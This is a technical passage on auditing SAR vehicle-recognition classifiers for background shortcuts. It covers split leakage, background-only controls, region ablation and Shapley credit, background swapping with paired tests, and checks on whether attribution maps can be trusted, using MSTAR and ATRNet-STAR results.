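A high score from the records can also be a false alarm, because a recorded detail can become a shortcut only if it leaves a visible trace in the image. Suppose a radar images each vehicle at 30-degree intervals and one lorry is parked four degrees askew. Its recorded directions will be 4, 34, 64 and so on, and a decision tree could identify the lorry from those numbers alone. A network would have difficulty measuring the angle that precisely from the image.

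### Searching for near-duplicates across the split

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising data-centre hardware in photographs, sets out a procedure that an auditor can copy. A program reduces each image to a perceptual hash, a string of 64 bits that changes little when the picture changes little. It then goes through the images in turn. An image that has no group yet starts one, and every ungrouped image whose hash differs from it in at most six bits joins. Whole groups then go to one side of the split. The leakage rate is

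*L* = test images with a group mate in training / all test images.

It is zero for the grouped split by construction. When the same images were split at random, it was 0.75.

Comparing files instead of pictures would miss some of these pairs. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) describes two programs with different file checksums whose images were identical, pixel for pixel, and were on opposite sides of a published split. It also uses a broader grouping rule, which puts A, B and C together if A matches B and B matches C. This rule could be too broad for radar data. If a radar has circled a vehicle in one-degree steps, each chip resembles the next, so the rule may put every chip of that vehicle in one group. Holding out whole flights avoids this problem, provided the records identify the flights.

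Removing duplicates doesn't make a test set independent of the training data. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) examined an archive of 23,620 solar cells. After a random split, 56.9% of the test cells had a duplicate in training, but 95.8% shared a publication with training cells and 99.8% shared an institution. For vehicle images, the equivalents of duplicate, publication and institution are the same view, the same flight and the same site. An auditor who removes only repeated views can still be testing the classifier on flights and sites that appear in its training data.

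ATRNet-STAR's standard split needs this check because it is random and Liu and colleagues' description doesn't mention keeping the four polarizations of each view together. If the chips were drawn one at a time, the chance that a test chip's three other polarizations all fell into the test set too would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. About 97% of the test chips would therefore have at least one other polarization of the same view in the training set.

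Siblings, the chips that show the same view in different polarizations, are similar enough that having them in both the training and test sets matters. When Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt network on one polarization and tested it on the other three, it scored 83.1%. It scored 21.1% when the test chips showed the vehicles from new directions instead. An auditor can determine how the split was made by matching chips on every recorded attribute except polarization. The manual also lists a version of the data that keeps the four polarizations of each view together, with 17,003 views for training and 7,243 for testing. Applying that split to the ordinary images and retraining would measure how much the siblings affect the score.

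### Training networks on the background alone

The most direct check is to remove the vehicles from the images, train a network on what is left, and measure how often it correctly predicts the missing vehicle's class. If the background is unrelated to the class, the network's accuracy will be no better than chance.

Radar researchers have known for two decades that MSTAR contains a shortcut. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005 found that several recognition methods scored highly because they exploited identical clutter in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating the scores to real conditions. Many later researchers ignored the warning. In *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018) complained that work with neural networks ignored the clutter correlation. They noted that cropping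 each chip to its centre removed much of the clutter but not all. A network they trained on clutter alone scored over 40%, four times the rate of guessing.

Shaya's experiments, published in November 2026, repeat the test with a modern network (ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on everyday photographs) and extend it to ATRNet-STAR. Shaya placed a square on each vehicle and trained separate networks on the whole chip, on the chip with the square blacked out, and on the square alone. The square is the same size for every vehicle in a run, so its size can't reveal which vehicles are large. Each network was trained and tested with the same masking, so the test didn't introduce blacked-out pixels that were absent from training. Shaya also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, because otherwise a bright vehicle could have affected the brightness of the ground even after it was blacked out.

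MSTAR vehicles are always in the middle of the chip, but ATRNet-STAR vehicles are not, so the position of the black square might itself be a clue. A fourth network therefore received only a map of which pixels were hidden. The scores are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% (96-pixel square removed) | 63.3% (80-pixel square removed) |
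| Vehicle square only | 98.5% (64-pixel square) | 87.3% (80-pixel square) |
| Position of the square only | Not applicable | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, a classifier given only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the edge of the chip can identify the missing vehicle almost three times out of four. Removing a smaller square, 64 pixels on a side, gives 74.9% accuracy, so the information is spread through the clutter and not concentrated beside the vehicle. A small network trained from scratch scored 61.8% on the 16-pixel frame and 39.9% on an 8-pixel frame, so the effect doesn't depend on a large network or on pretraining on photographs.

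The ATRNet-STAR result is more surprising, because the dataset's makers criticised MSTAR for this correlation and collected in five scenes to avoid it. A classifier trained on the background is still right 25 times as often as guessing, and the position of the square explains very little of that. Shaya limited training to 800 chips per class for every input, which is why the whole-chip score is below the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues report for a ConvNeXt.

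These percentages aren't the shares of accuracy due to vehicle and ground. On MSTAR the two partial scores add up to far more than 100%, because either part alone is enough to classify most chips. The labels "vehicle" and "background" are also imprecise. The median vehicle box in ATRNet-STAR fills only about a third of the 80-pixel square, so most of the typical "vehicle only" picture is ground.

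The background pictures probably also contain some shadow. An 80-pixel square extends about five or six metres from its centre if the pixel spacing is close to the resolution, but a car 1.9 metres tall, seen at 15 degrees, casts a seven-metre shadow that ends outside the square. Shadow can be informative. Shaya cites a 2018 experiment by Heiligers and Huizing in which the shadow alone gave 77.0% on MSTAR. The ends of a long bus might also stick out of the square. An auditor who repeats the test should count the boxes that are bigger than the square and add a run with the shadow removed. When Shaya tested ATRNet-STAR on new scenes, the background score fell to 6.9%, even though vehicles cast shadows in those scenes too. This is indirect evidence that ground matters more than shadow in that dataset.

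Near-duplicates cast more serious doubt on the 63.3%. Two chips of the same view in different polarizations contain the same trees and stones, so a background network could match a test chip to its sibling in the training set and copy the label. Because of the limit on training, Shaya's networks learned from 28,800 of the collection's 97,375 chips. If the official split drew chips one at a time, about 65% of the test chips would have had at least one sibling among those 28,800. Shaya refuses to make new random splits because neighbouring views are near-duplicates, but used the official split unchanged, even though it is also random. It is unknown how far the background score would fall if siblings were kept on the same side of the split, and the whole-chip score would probably fall too.

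The MSTAR score doesn't have this weakness, because the training and test chips were imaged at different depression angles. Its background shortcut is therefore the better established of the two, although the vehicles apparently stood on the same ground in both sets.

### A shortcut in the data may go unused

The background-only network's 73.3% score shows that the MSTAR data contain a shortcut, but not that any particular classifier trained on them uses it. That network could learn only from the ground, whereas the classifier under audit was also trained on the vehicles and may have learned to ignore the ground. Similarly, the 98.5% shows that the vehicle is sufficient for a high score, but a classifier trained on whole chips may still rely on something else.

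Networks trained on the same data can differ a lot in how much they rely on a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, in a different place for each class. The three kinds of network they trained on these pictures all did almost perfectly when tested with the patch and much worse without it. Accuracy fell least for convolutional networks, which build up an image from local patterns, and most for vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole image. Higher learning rates increased the reliance on the white patch. The ranking may not carry over to radar, because a white square that predicts the class every time is a cruder cue than damp grass.

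Networks trained on MSTAR itself also vary in how much they rely on clutter. Li and colleagues estimated how much each part of the chip contributed to the answers of eight trained networks. Clutter's share was 27% in one network and 50% in another, though both scored above 97% on the standard test. To find out how much a classifier relies on clutter, the auditor has to hide or replace parts of the images shown to it after training.

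A background-only score near chance makes a background shortcut much less likely, but only if the control network is good enough to find the information. Shaya's small network scored 11 points lower than ConvNeXt-Small on the same MSTAR backgrounds, so the control should be at least as capable as the classifier under audit. The test also covers only what lies outside the square. Mud on the hull, a number painted on the roof of the only vehicle of its type, and sensor noise that runs through the whole image can all identify the class from inside the square, and a network trained on the square alone will use them and get an excellent score.

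## Removing and swapping parts of the image to see what the classifier uses

Region ablation means hiding or replacing part of an image and recording how a trained classifier's output changes. The auditor only needs to feed the classifier images and read its outputs, so the test also works when a contractor won't share the software's code.

### Hiding the vehicle, its shadow and the ground

The auditor starts with a mask for each test chip that separates the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter. SARbake is a public set of masks for MSTAR. Its makers derived the outlines from 3D computer models of the vehicles, and Li and colleagues warn that some don't quite fit the images. A mask that is too tight leaves the edge of the vehicle in the clutter region, which makes the clutter look more useful to the classifier than it is.

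Next the auditor chooses the fill, the pixels that replace a hidden region, which are usually black. Each of the three regions can be visible or hidden, which gives eight versions of every chip, from the complete image to a blank one. The auditor runs the unchanged classifier on all of them and calculates its accuracy for each version and class.

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, did this for every version except the blank one. They took AlexNet, an early convolutional network pretrained on photographs, trained it further on MSTAR, and blacked out regions of the test chips. The table gives accuracy over all ten classes and for four individual classes.

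| What the network saw | All classes | BTR-70 carrier | ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | BRDM-2 scout car | ZIL-131 truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Vehicle hidden | 27% | 29% | 4% | 88% | 97% |
| Shadow hidden | 65% | 98% | 72% | 13% | 74% |
| Clutter hidden | 33% | 5% | 99% | 9% | 34% |
| Vehicle alone | 34% | 6% | 99% | 3% | 36% |
| Shadow alone | 16% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 48% |
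| Clutter alone | 23% | 70% | 4% | 37% | 97% |

Overall, hiding the ground reduced recognition almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the effect varied widely between classes. From the vehicle alone, the network recognised 99% of the ZSU-23-4 chips but only 6% of the BTR-70 chips. It recognised 70% of the BTR-70 chips from the ground alone. Belloni and colleagues think the correlated clutter in MSTAR may explain the BTR-70 result. They also point out that some radar echoes bounce between the vehicle and the ground and appear outside the vehicle's outline, so the clutter may contain a little real information about the vehicle's shape.

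The ZIL-131 looks like the worst case, since the network recognised 97% of the trucks after they were removed from the images. But Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may default to "ZIL" when it is uncertain, which would produce a high score on the trucks even when the image was uninformative. The same doubt applies to other results. Chips with only the shadow visible are almost entirely black, and on these the network correctly labelled 80% of the D7 bulldozers and 48% of the ZIL trucks, but at most 8% of any other class. It could be using the shadows of those two vehicles, or it could be labelling almost any black chip "D7" or "ZIL". To tell which, the auditor should count how often masked chips of the other classes receive each label. The ZSU-23-4's 99% needs the same check.

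Belloni and colleagues also slid a black square, 11 pixels wide, across chips that they had rotated so every vehicle faced the same way. For the T-72, the BMP-2, the 2S1 howitzer and the ZSU-23-4, accuracy fell most when the square covered the highest part of the vehicle, which on a tank is the turret. For the BRDM-2 and BTR-70, covering the ground lowered accuracy more than covering the vehicle. For the ZIL, accuracy changed little wherever the square was. The default-answer explanation could account for this, but it could also happen if several parts of the truck are each enough to identify it, because the square hides only one at a time.

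### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

It is tempting to read a region's importance off a single row, but different rows give different answers. Taking the clutter away from a complete chip costs 65 points (98 to 33), whereas showing the clutter by itself gives a score only 13 points above guessing. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging. Imagine revealing the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score rises when region *i* appears. The Shapley value of *i* is the average rise:

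φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of regions, *S* runs over every set of regions that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the size of that set, and *v* is the score when only the regions in the set are visible. With three regions, the weight is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets containing one other region, and 1/3 when *S* contains both other regions.

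The calculation needs a score for a blank chip, which Belloni and colleagues don't give. A reasonable assumption is 10%, because a network gives every blank chip the same label and, with ten equally common classes, that label is right one time in ten. The overall column then gives:

- Vehicle: (34 − 10)/3 + (33 − 16)/6 + (65 − 23)/6 + (98 − 27)/3 = 41.5 points
- Clutter: (23 − 10)/3 + (27 − 16)/6 + (65 − 34)/6 + (98 − 33)/3 = 33.0 points
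- Shadow: (16 − 10)/3 + (33 − 34)/6 + (27 − 23)/6 + (98 − 65)/3 = 13.5 points

The three values add up to 88, the difference between the scores for the complete chip (98) and the blank one (10). The clutter gets 37.5% of the credit. If the blank chip scored 0% instead, each region would gain 3.3 points and their ranking would stay the same. About two thirds of the clutter's credit comes from its last term, the loss from blacking out the ground in a complete chip, so the result depends heavily on whether that loss is genuine.

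The clutter shares that Li and colleagues reported for eight networks trained on MSTAR are Shapley values. For *v* they used the network's raw score for the correct class instead of its accuracy, and they filled hidden regions with faint noise instead of black. Raw scores aren't comparable between networks, so they reported each region's value as a share of the total. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, scored 98.2% on the standard test but also relied most on clutter, which had a share of 49.7%, against 27.4% for the vehicle. AM-CNN, which had the smallest clutter share, scored one point lower on the test, and its vehicle share was 53.2%. In four of the eight networks, the clutter's share was larger than the vehicle's.

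Li and colleagues used the same measure to test whether the clutter's brightness was a cue. They multiplied the clutter in each chip by 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20), where SCR is the original signal-to-clutter ratio in decibels and SCR′ is the new one. For example, lowering the ratio from 18 decibels to 12 makes the clutter twice as bright. The vehicle and the texture of the ground don't change, so the resulting fall in the clutter's share comes from brightness.

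Two other experiments on MSTAR suggest that the brightness of the clutter strongly affects accuracy. In *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) darkened the clutter in the test chips by 3 decibels, to about 70% of its original brightness. The accuracy of six networks fell by 24 to 63 points. Brightening the clutter by the same ratio lowered accuracy by 35 to 73 points. They had trained the networks without adding noise or rotating the images, which may have made the networks unusually fragile.

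The clutter's brightness can also depend on how software converts radar data into pictures. *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the ready-made MSTAR pictures taken at 30 degrees, the ground behind the BRDM-2 is much brighter than the ground behind the 2S1 howitzer. A network trained on such pictures scored 97.2%, but its score dropped to 65.3% on new test pictures made from the raw data with balanced contrast. A network trained on balanced pictures reached 88.5%, so most of the drop came from the first network rather than from missing information in the new pictures.

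### When the fill causes the error

The main objection to region ablation is that blacking out a large area of a chip produces an image unlike those the network was trained on, so accuracy may drop even if the network wasn't using the covered area. With only the vehicle visible, Belloni and colleagues' network scored 34% on MSTAR, while Shaya's, which had been trained on such images, scored 98.5%. Belloni and colleagues' network was therefore either relying on the ground or failing because the blacked-out images were unfamiliar, and we can't tell which from the ablation result alone.

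This confusion is well documented in photographs. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in everyday pictures and showed them to ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. When half of each picture was hidden at random, the network's answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which look rather like a pattern of black squares. Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers hid the least relevant squares first. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example in which a network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but answered "healthy" when irrelevant parts were blacked out, although the tumour was still visible.

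Sridhar and colleagues describe a way to measure how much masking shifts the mix of labels a classifier gives. If *p* is the share of complete images that receive a given label and *q* is the share of masked images that receive it, the shift is the sum over all labels of *q* ln(*q*/*p*). It is zero when the shares don't change. Suppose a classifier uses ten labels equally often on complete images, but labels half the masked images "ZIL" and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine labels. The shift is 0.51. If it labelled every masked image "ZIL", the shift would be 2.30. A large value means the masked results may be mostly default answers. It doesn't prove that the fill caused them, because a network that depended on the ground might also give a default answer once the ground was removed.

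The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with several fills. Peng and colleagues kept the vehicle and its shadow and replaced the clutter with black, random noise, or real clutter from elsewhere in the MSTAR collection. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Black | Noise | Real clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 55.5 | 27.7 | 47.6 |
| AM-CNN | 62.4 | 28.0 | 48.9 |
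| MVGGNet | 78.2 | 53.4 | 69.7 |
| ResNet18 | 73.4 | 68.0 | 56.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 85.9 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 83.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 |

All three fills remove the original clutter completely, so any difference between their results comes from the fill itself. A-ConvNet lost twice as much with black as with noise. The ranking of the networks also changes, since ShuffleNetV2 did worst with black and ResNet18 did worst with noise. An auditor who used only black would have exaggerated the problem for every network. Still, every network lost at least 27 points with every fill, which is hard to explain if they weren't using the ground. Using several fills can't rule out that all of them differ from the training images in the same way, for instance because each leaves a sharp edge around the vehicle.

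The effect also varies between types of network. *How Far Is Too Far?* tested 35 models on photographs of objects placed on black, white and noisy backgrounds, and found little difference between the backgrounds. This may be because large networks are trained on millions of photographs, including some of objects on plain backgrounds. It would be unwise to assume the same result for a small radar network without checking.

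Belloni and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to fill hidden areas with noise that follows the brightness distribution of the clutter. They were concerned about the shadow because it is already nearly black, so blacking it out barely changes the image and may make the shadow seem less important than it is. But matched noise keeps the average brightness of the ground, which is one of the suspected shortcuts, so a network that identified vehicles by the brightness of the grass could still pass this test.

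The auditor can also put a mask of the same size and shape somewhere else. If a vehicle-shaped patch lowers accuracy by 70 points when it covers the vehicle and by 5 when it covers empty ground, the black patch itself explains little of the drop. This control works well for hiding the vehicle but not for hiding the clutter, which covers most of the chip and leaves nowhere else to put a mask of equal size.

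Other remedies involve the network itself. Jain and colleagues found that retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with half the squares missing made it much steadier, but retraining produces a different classifier from the one under audit. A vision transformer works on separate patches, so they could leave out the hidden ones instead of filling them, and the transformer mostly kept its original answers. This method requires access to the model's internals and doesn't apply to convolutional networks.

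Sridhar and colleagues propose a fix that takes less compute, adjusting the network's output scores without changing the network itself. They fit the adjustment so that the prediction for a masked image agrees with the prediction for the complete one. This did well on medical data, but if an auditor fits it on chips with the clutter hidden, it will learn to cancel the dependence on clutter that the audit is meant to detect. Placing the masks at random only partly solves this problem, because most of a SAR chip is clutter and random masks will mostly hide clutter too.

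### Swapping the background

A more realistic test puts the vehicle on different real ground. Geng and colleagues cut the MSTAR team's pictures of empty countryside into 1,159 chips showing fields, trees, roads, streams, car parks and small buildings. They split 175 of these into separate pools for training and testing, and used the SARbake masks to replace the clutter in each vehicle chip, pixel by pixel. Networks trained on the original chips scored only 50% to 60% on the swapped ones. Training on chips with backgrounds from the training pool raised the scores above 90%.

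Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Contrastive Learning Model Based Background Debiasing in SAR ATR*, replaced each vehicle's background with one from a randomly chosen class. They tested a standard network and a second network that they had trained to give similar internal representations to the same vehicle on different backgrounds. Both scored 96.2% on the ordinary test, but with the replaced backgrounds the standard network's accuracy fell to 54.4% and the second network's to 94.4%. The second network's accuracy on the BRDM-2 scout car fell further, from 97% to 83%, and it labelled 24 of the 274 scout cars as howitzers. The auditor should therefore compare results class by class.

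The retrained networks' success shows that the swapped chips still contain enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that the original networks failed because of the ground. Retraining also taught the networks to tolerate the seams left by cutting and pasting, so the seams may have caused part of the original drop.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in *Noise or Signal* by pasting objects from photographs onto two kinds of background, one from another picture of the same class and one from a picture of a random class. Both have seams, but only the random background can mislead the network about the class. A ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. It lost about 14 points even when the background's class stayed the same, so only the other 6 can be attributed to misleading backgrounds. Comparing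 the random-background scores with those on the original pictures would have overstated the reliance on background roughly threefold. The radar experiments by Geng, Zhang and their colleagues compared swapped chips with untouched ones, so some of their large drops may be exaggerated in the same way.

Averages over random backgrounds can also understate the danger. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network answer with the background's class. An opponent who can choose where to park a vehicle may be able to do some of this searching.

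When the auditor pastes a vehicle from a radar image onto new ground, that ground should come from the same sensor at the same depression angle. The auditor should keep the ground's brightness relative to the vehicle the same in one run and vary it in another, to separate the effect of texture from that of brightness. The vehicle's shadow has to move with it. The pasted vehicle will still include echoes that bounced off the old ground, which even careful masking can't remove.

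### A paired test

The fairest test is to show the classifier the same vehicle on two backgrounds and compare its outputs for each pair. The auditor should paste the vehicle in both cases, once onto another patch of the familiar ground and once onto new ground. Suppose an auditor does this for 500 chips and gets these results.

| | Right on new ground | Wrong on new ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on familiar ground** | 410 | 60 |
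| **Wrong on familiar ground** | 20 | 10 |

Accuracy is 94% on the familiar ground and 86% on the new ground. The two images in each pair differ only in the ground, and the flip rate is the share of pairs in which the label changes. It includes the 80 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, plus any in which one wrong label replaced another. If there are 4 of those, the flip rate is 84 out of 500, or 16.8%.

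McNemar's test shows whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. It ignores the pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong. If the new ground were no harder than the old, the remaining 80 pairs should split about evenly. The test statistic is

(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 20 or more less than once in 100,000. With only a handful of such pairs, the auditor should use an exact binomial calculation instead.

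An audit needs both the flip rate and McNemar's test, because the flip rate measures how often changing the ground changes the classifier's answer, while the test checks whether it changes accuracy. If the 80 pairs had split 40 to 40, the test statistic would be zero and the two accuracies identical, but the ground would still have changed the answer in at least 80 pairs, or about one in six. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so 500 pairs from ten vehicles, many of them near-duplicates, are much weaker evidence than the formula suggests. It would be sensible to report the flip rate for each vehicle separately and check whether the rates are similar.

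### Edited and generated images

With photographs, the auditor can also use an image generator to change one thing in the scene. Georgia Tech's *Stress Test Method Detects When Object Recognition Models are Using Shortcuts* (2023) describes a tool called LANCE that automates this. One program writes a caption for a photograph, a language model changes one detail in the caption, and an image generator alters the picture to match. Classifiers that could recognise seat belts in cars did worse when the tool moved them to a bus. For a military classifier, the caption might change from "a T-72 on grass" to "a T-72 on snow".

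The generator may also change the tank. If it shortens the gun or adds a road wheel, a different answer from the classifier may be reasonable. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, includes an automatic check for stray edits. A detector finds the object that the edit should change, and a second program traces its outline. The software then lines up the original and edited pictures and counts the pixels that differ. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside have. Failed edits get one more attempt, which succeeds about a fifth of the time, and the researchers discard the rest.

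To test for a background shortcut, the auditor instead needs a large change outside the vehicle's outline and almost none inside it. Thresholds as loose as Ding and colleagues' would accept an edit that removed the gun barrel, because the barrel takes up so few pixels. A safer method is to paste the original vehicle back over the edited picture and inspect the edges. Someone trained in vehicle recognition should also identify the vehicles in the edited pictures without seeing the originals, and the auditor should discard any picture this person gets wrong. The test report should give the number of discarded pictures, because the failures may be concentrated in the most cluttered scenes.

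Editing the vehicle itself is useful for checking permitted cues, but an unchanged answer can be correct. Ding and colleagues point out that a car without headlights is still recognisable as a car. Similarly, a network that uses both the turret and the barrel may still answer "T-72" with the barrel gone. The auditor should record the class score as well as the label, and remove the cues both singly and in combination.

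Generated images are much less trustworthy for radar. Geng and colleagues argue that a generator shouldn't be the only source of SAR vehicles unless it models the radar signal, even though a generator can produce convincing images of handbags from a dozen photographs. The brightness of each radar pixel depends on the waveform, the viewing angle and the way the vehicle's surfaces scatter the pulse, and an image can look right even when the effects of all three are wrong. Physics-based simulations are better but imperfect. In the SAMPLE collection, which pairs real chips with simulated ones, the radar return from the simulated ground is noticeably weaker than that from the real ground, so moving a vehicle from one to the other would also change the signal-to-clutter ratio. For now, auditors of radar classifiers are better off pasting measured vehicles onto measured clutter.

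## Attribution maps and how to tell whether they can be trusted

Region ablation requires the auditor to decide in advance which regions to hide. An attribution map instead scores every pixel or small patch for its influence on one output of the classifier, usually the score of the class it chose. Software displays these values as a heat map over the image. The maps are quick to produce and may draw attention to something the auditor hadn't thought of. But some popular methods produce convincing maps that hardly depend on what the network has learned, so the auditor has to test the map before using it to judge the classifier.

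### What the main methods compute

The simplest map is the input gradient. If *S*(*x*) is the class score for image *x*, the attribution of pixel *i* is ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The gradient can miss a pixel that matters, because a network's response may level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

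Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline *x*′, usually an all-black picture, and adds up the gradients on the straight path between the two:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The pixel attributions add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′), the whole difference in score between the image and the baseline. But a pixel with the same value as in the baseline always gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, a completely black radar shadow gets no attribution, even if the network depends on it.

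Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. In the common ε version, unit *j* receives

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ [ *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / (Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ + ε) ] *R*ₖ

where *a* is a unit's activation, *w* is the weight of a connection, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every possible image can get different LRP maps, because the result depends on how the networks are built inside.

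Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for convolutional networks, works on the feature maps *A*ᵏ of the last convolutional layer. Each feature map records where in the image the network found a certain pattern. The method weights each one by its average gradient and adds them up:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ, map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

Here *y* is the class score, *Z* is the number of cells in a feature map, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The resulting map has only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. On a 128-pixel MSTAR chip, each cell would be about 9 pixels wide, too coarse to separate a gun barrel from the grass beside it.

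Random-mask methods need no access to the network's interior. The best known is *RISE* (2018), which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the class score each time. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives its formula as

*a*ᵢ = E[ *S*(*x* ⊙ *M*) *M*ᵢ ] / E[*M*ᵢ]

where *M* is a random mask with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, and ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. The attribution of a pixel is the average score over the masks that leave it visible.

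| Method | Access the auditor needs | Work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gradients of the score | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients of the score | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| LRP | Weights and activations of every layer | One backward pass with special rules |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps of one layer, and their gradients | One forward and one partial backward pass |
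| RISE | Images in, class scores out | Thousands of forward passes |

If a contractor supplies only a sealed program, RISE is the only method in the table that the auditor can use, and it requires the program to output scores as well as labels.

### Turning a map into a number

To avoid judging maps by eye, the auditor can measure how much of the attribution falls on the vehicle. With a mask around the vehicle, the share is

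*P* = sum of positive attributions inside the mask / sum of positive attributions in the whole image.

The auditor compares *P* with the share of the image that the mask covers. If the vehicle fills 10% of the chip and gets 40% of the positive attribution, its pixels get four times the average. The other 60% still lies outside the vehicle, so a report should include both figures.

An attribution map depends heavily on the method used to compute it. Suppose an image chip has 100 pixels: 10 of vehicle with brightness 0.8, 10 of shadow with brightness 0, and 80 of clutter with brightness 0.2. A classifier computes its score for "T-72" as *V* + 0.5*C* − *D*, where *V*, *C* and *D* are the total brightness of the vehicle, clutter and shadow. The score is 8 + 8 − 0 = 16, so the clutter contributes as much as the vehicle. The table gives each region's total attribution.

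| Method | Vehicle | Clutter | Shadow | Vehicle's share of positive attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 10 | 40 | −10 | 20% |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline (0) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients, grey baseline (0.2) | 6 | 0 | 2 | 75% |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline (1) | −2 | −32 | 10 | 0% |
| RISE, each pixel hidden half the time | 84 | 644 | 80 | 10% |

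All of these figures are calculated correctly. The grey baseline compares the chip with a uniform field as bright as the clutter, so the clutter gets no attribution. But doubling the brightness of the ground would raise the score by 8, and an auditor who used only this baseline would miss that shortcut. RISE gives a low share because its attributions are average scores rather than differences. Every pixel gets about 8, the average score with half the pixels hidden, and the informative pixels get slightly more. Subtracting 8 from each pixel's attribution leaves 4 for the vehicle and 4 for the clutter, a 50% share each.

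The auditor should therefore fix the method, the baseline and any subtraction before seeing results, and try at least two baselines. They should also average the share over many chips of each class. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that most studies examine maps one at a time, without a statistical test across the data set. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) found that adding up attribution by type of image region can reveal shortcuts that barely affect accuracy.

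### Conflicting maps of radar chips

The best-known use of attribution maps on radar images is Heiligers and Huizing's 2018 study. As Shaya recounts, they applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional network that was 97.6% accurate on MSTAR and found that it relied on ground clutter for 6 of the 10 classes. When they used segmentation masks to keep only the vehicles, accuracy was still 97.2%. The network therefore relied on clutter even though the vehicles alone contained almost all the information needed for a high score.

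*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) came to the opposite conclusion, that a network trained on the same benchmark used only the vehicle and that clutter "plays no role". Besides Grad-CAM, it used LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image, and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values.

The difference between the two networks may be real, since Li and colleagues found that a network's structure and training method affect how much it relies on clutter. But a heat map is weak evidence that clutter plays no role. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so it can miss ground that counts against a class. Even when the map highlights only the vehicle, the network may still have used the ground around it. In VGG-16, a common convolutional network, each cell of the last convolutional layer receives input from a square 196 pixels wide in a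 224-pixel picture, so a cell over the vehicle can contain information about the grass. Replacing the clutter and counting how many answers change would be a more direct test for both networks.

### Randomising the network

If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Input gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map with random weights as with trained ones.

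"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test in which a network was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no general link between images and classes. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, so the map would look plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

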